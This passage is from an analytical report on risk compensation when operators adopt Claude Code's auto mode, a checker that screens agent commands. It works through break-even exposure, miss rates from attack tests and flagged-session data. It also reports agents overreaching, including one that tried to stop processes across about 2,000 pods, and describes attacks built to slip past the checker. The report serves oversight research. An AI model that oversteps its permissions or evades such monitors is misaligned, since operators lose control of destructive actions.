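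Assuming that people and auto mode miss commands independently would have caused a small error in the tester experiment. Under that assumption, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have gotten past both, and 110 actually did. For an operator who kept reading every prompt after adding the checker, the break-even point would be 8.3 instead of 9.1.

Repeated failures by one checker can matter much more. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database and both of its backups, and the checker misses 11% of such commands. If the misses are independent, all three copies are lost about once in 750 attempts. If the same mistake about what the user wanted makes the checker miss all three commands together, they are lost about once in nine attempts. The average number of deletions that get through is the same in both cases, but losing all three copies may be a disaster rather than the nuisance of losing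 one. Running many agents behind the same checker creates the same danger, because a single blind spot can affect them all.

### Operators who were already careful

The break-even point also depends on how many dangerous actions the operator used to miss. The table uses two miss rates for auto mode: 11% from the tester experiment and 17% from the real cases of overreach.

| Share of dangerous actions the operator used to miss | Break-even exposure if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even exposure if auto mode misses 17% |
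|---|---|---|
| 86% (the testers) | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.9 times | 0.6 times |
| 5% | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

If this value is below 1, switching to auto mode increases expected harm unless the agent does less than before. Someone who missed only one dangerous action in twenty would have to cut the agent's work by more than half to stay as safe as before the switch.

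Operators may not know which row they belong in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where agents could do the most damage, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did.

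### Evidence from flagged sessions

Records of real use include any extra risks operators took. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had opted in to having their data used. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

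Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages do not give total harm, which also depends on how many sessions there were and how many of them Anthropic's systems flagged:

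sessions with serious harm = all sessions × share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions, 63 of those would contain serious harm. If they flagged 3% of the auto mode sessions, 72 would, even though the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower (2.4% rather than 6.3%). Anthropic published only this share, which is the last term in the formula. Auto mode would have produced more harmful sessions in total if it had over 2.6 times as many flagged sessions as manual approval. The count also leaves out harm in sessions that the systems never flagged, and a session with ten harmful actions counts the same as a session with one.

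The type of work may explain part of the gap. Some engineers turn off auto mode when they work on live systems, as Anthropic advises, so manual sessions probably included more work that could cause serious harm. But auto mode sessions may have contained more actions each, and a per-action comparison would then favour auto mode more strongly. The figures are weak evidence that operators did not use up the safety gain within each session, and they don't show whether operators ran enough extra sessions to do so.

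### Measures that limit what agents can do

A deployer can stop operators from widening permissions beyond what the safeguard covers. Auto mode does this by suspending very broad permission rules, which would otherwise let some of the most powerful commands skip the checker. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrower rules stay in force, and a rule that lets the agent run one script may also let it run that script with a destructive option. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the checker, but this delays commands that used to run immediately.

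The suspended rules also take effect again when the operator leaves auto mode. An engineer who switches to manual approval to be more careful with a live database could find the agent running Python commands without asking, because a rule the engineer wrote months earlier applies again.

Another measure limits severity by forbidding some actions, however much the operator trusts the checker. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. Deployers can add their own bans. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it, and that a manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages.

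Bans also block legitimate work. An operator who needs a forbidden action must run it by hand or leave auto mode, and leaving removes the checker from everything else the agent does until the operator switches back. An operator who writes a new list of bans without including the default rules deletes the built-in ban on leaking data. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate kind of rule that the software enforces before calling the checker.

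Auto mode returns to human approval after repeated blocks. This can stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but it does nothing about dangerous actions that the checker misses, since those don't count as blocks. It also passes the hardest decisions to a person who may approve them without reading, and auto mode resumes once that person approves the action. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended run, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action. The fallback therefore no longer limits overnight runs, where exposure can grow the most.

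Deployers can limit exposure directly by capping the number of actions, parallel agents or unattended hours. They can use the break-even calculation to set an initial cap. To keep at least half of the gain in the tester experiment, a deployer would need to hold exposure to 4.4 times its original level, or 2.2 times if it expected average severity to double.

A cap on the number of actions prevents some work that would have been worth the risk, and the number of actions is a crude measure of exposure to harm. An agent at Anthropic once tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but it might have counted as only one action under a cap. Limiting what each agent can access avoids this problem. Gusto, for example, routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a system that limits their permissions before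 auto mode examines anything.

### Publishing miss rates

Operators who know how much a checker misses are less likely to trust it too much. A published miss rate can still mislead them, because it describes only the cases in the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones auto mode would miss. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

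Apollo then tested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic's fixes work beyond the particular examples it studied. But the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and all the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

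Other tests of auto mode have produced very different rates. The last column shows how much exposure would have to grow to cancel the benefit for an operator who previously had no checks.

| Cases tested | Miss rate | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 17.5 times |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | 14 times |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% | 9 times |
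| Real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% | 6 times |
| Ambiguous tasks, tested by Yang and colleagues | 54% | 1.8 times |
| Ambiguous tasks, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81% | 1.2 times |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, which explains some of the variation. An operator who read only the first row might still believe that a tenfold increase in exposure was safe, when on ambiguous tasks even doubling exposure would more than cancel the benefit. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also describe how they decided which actions were unauthorised, what limits the requests included, and what information the checker could see.

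A miss rate of zero is particularly easy to misread, because putting it into the formula would imply that exposure could grow without limit. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test prompt injection, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the attacks almost never worked on these models without auto mode either. The test therefore shows little about how much protection the checker adds.

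### Safeguards that operators do not see

Road users rarely respond to safety changes they can't see, so a developer might limit risk compensation by hiding a safeguard from operators. An operator who doesn't know that a second checker is running has no reason to widen permissions because of it. Nobody has yet tested this with AI agents.

Hiding a safeguard can also leave people unable to respond when it fails or behaves unexpectedly. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and cited the subsystem's record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about, and fatal accidents followed. Because the subsystem could act on the aircraft, it is a better comparison for an AI safeguard that changes or stops an agent's work than for one that only monitors it.

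Even a safeguard that blocks only an occasional command can mislead an operator who doesn't know about it. The operator may credit the agent for a clean record that the safeguard produced, then move the same work to a product without that safeguard. An administrator may remove another layer of protection without realising that the hidden safeguard doesn't cover the same actions.

Keeping a safeguard secret from operators makes most sense when it is a backstop that needs nothing from them, such as a second sandbox around the first. The deployer's administrators should still know about it, because they decide which other safeguards to keep. Operators need to know about any safeguard they rely on when they grant permissions. A developer can discourage overreliance by describing specific gaps, for example by stating in the settings menu that auto mode does not check most edits inside the project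 folder.

### What to record before and after

To tell whether its operators have used up a safety gain, a deployer needs records of what they were doing before the gain. Most deployers do not keep such records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

| What to record | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Folders, networks and accounts each agent can reach, and the operator's standing rules |
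| Number of actions | Commands, outside connections, sessions and unattended hours |
| Severity | Cost of each harmful action, and the most it could have cost |
| Overhead | Prompts answered, time spent waiting, harmless actions blocked and computing costs |

Suppose these records show that agents went from 20,000 actions a month to 50,000 after the switch to auto mode, and that the average loss from a harmful action rose from $400 to $600. Exposure multiplied by severity would be 3.75 times its old level. If operators had missed the same share of dangerous actions before the switch as the testers did, expected harm would still have fallen by about half, with an offset of 40%. If they had missed only 20%, expected harm would have doubled.

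The miss rate is harder to record, because a log of blocked actions does not show what the checker let through. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the checker misses 11% of those, about one action in 9,000 is a miss, so a random sample of 1,000 approved actions would probably contain none. Reviewers would find more by concentrating on deletions, payments and data sent to outsiders. A deployer could also insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's research vendor did, and count how many the operators and the checker each catch.

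The deployer should start recording several weeks before it introduces the safeguard, and note which model each agent uses. If a better model arrives in the same month, a fall in harmful actions may have nothing to do with the safeguard. Introducing the safeguard to randomly chosen teams first would separate its effect from the new model's, since every team would get the new model but only some would have the safeguard at first.
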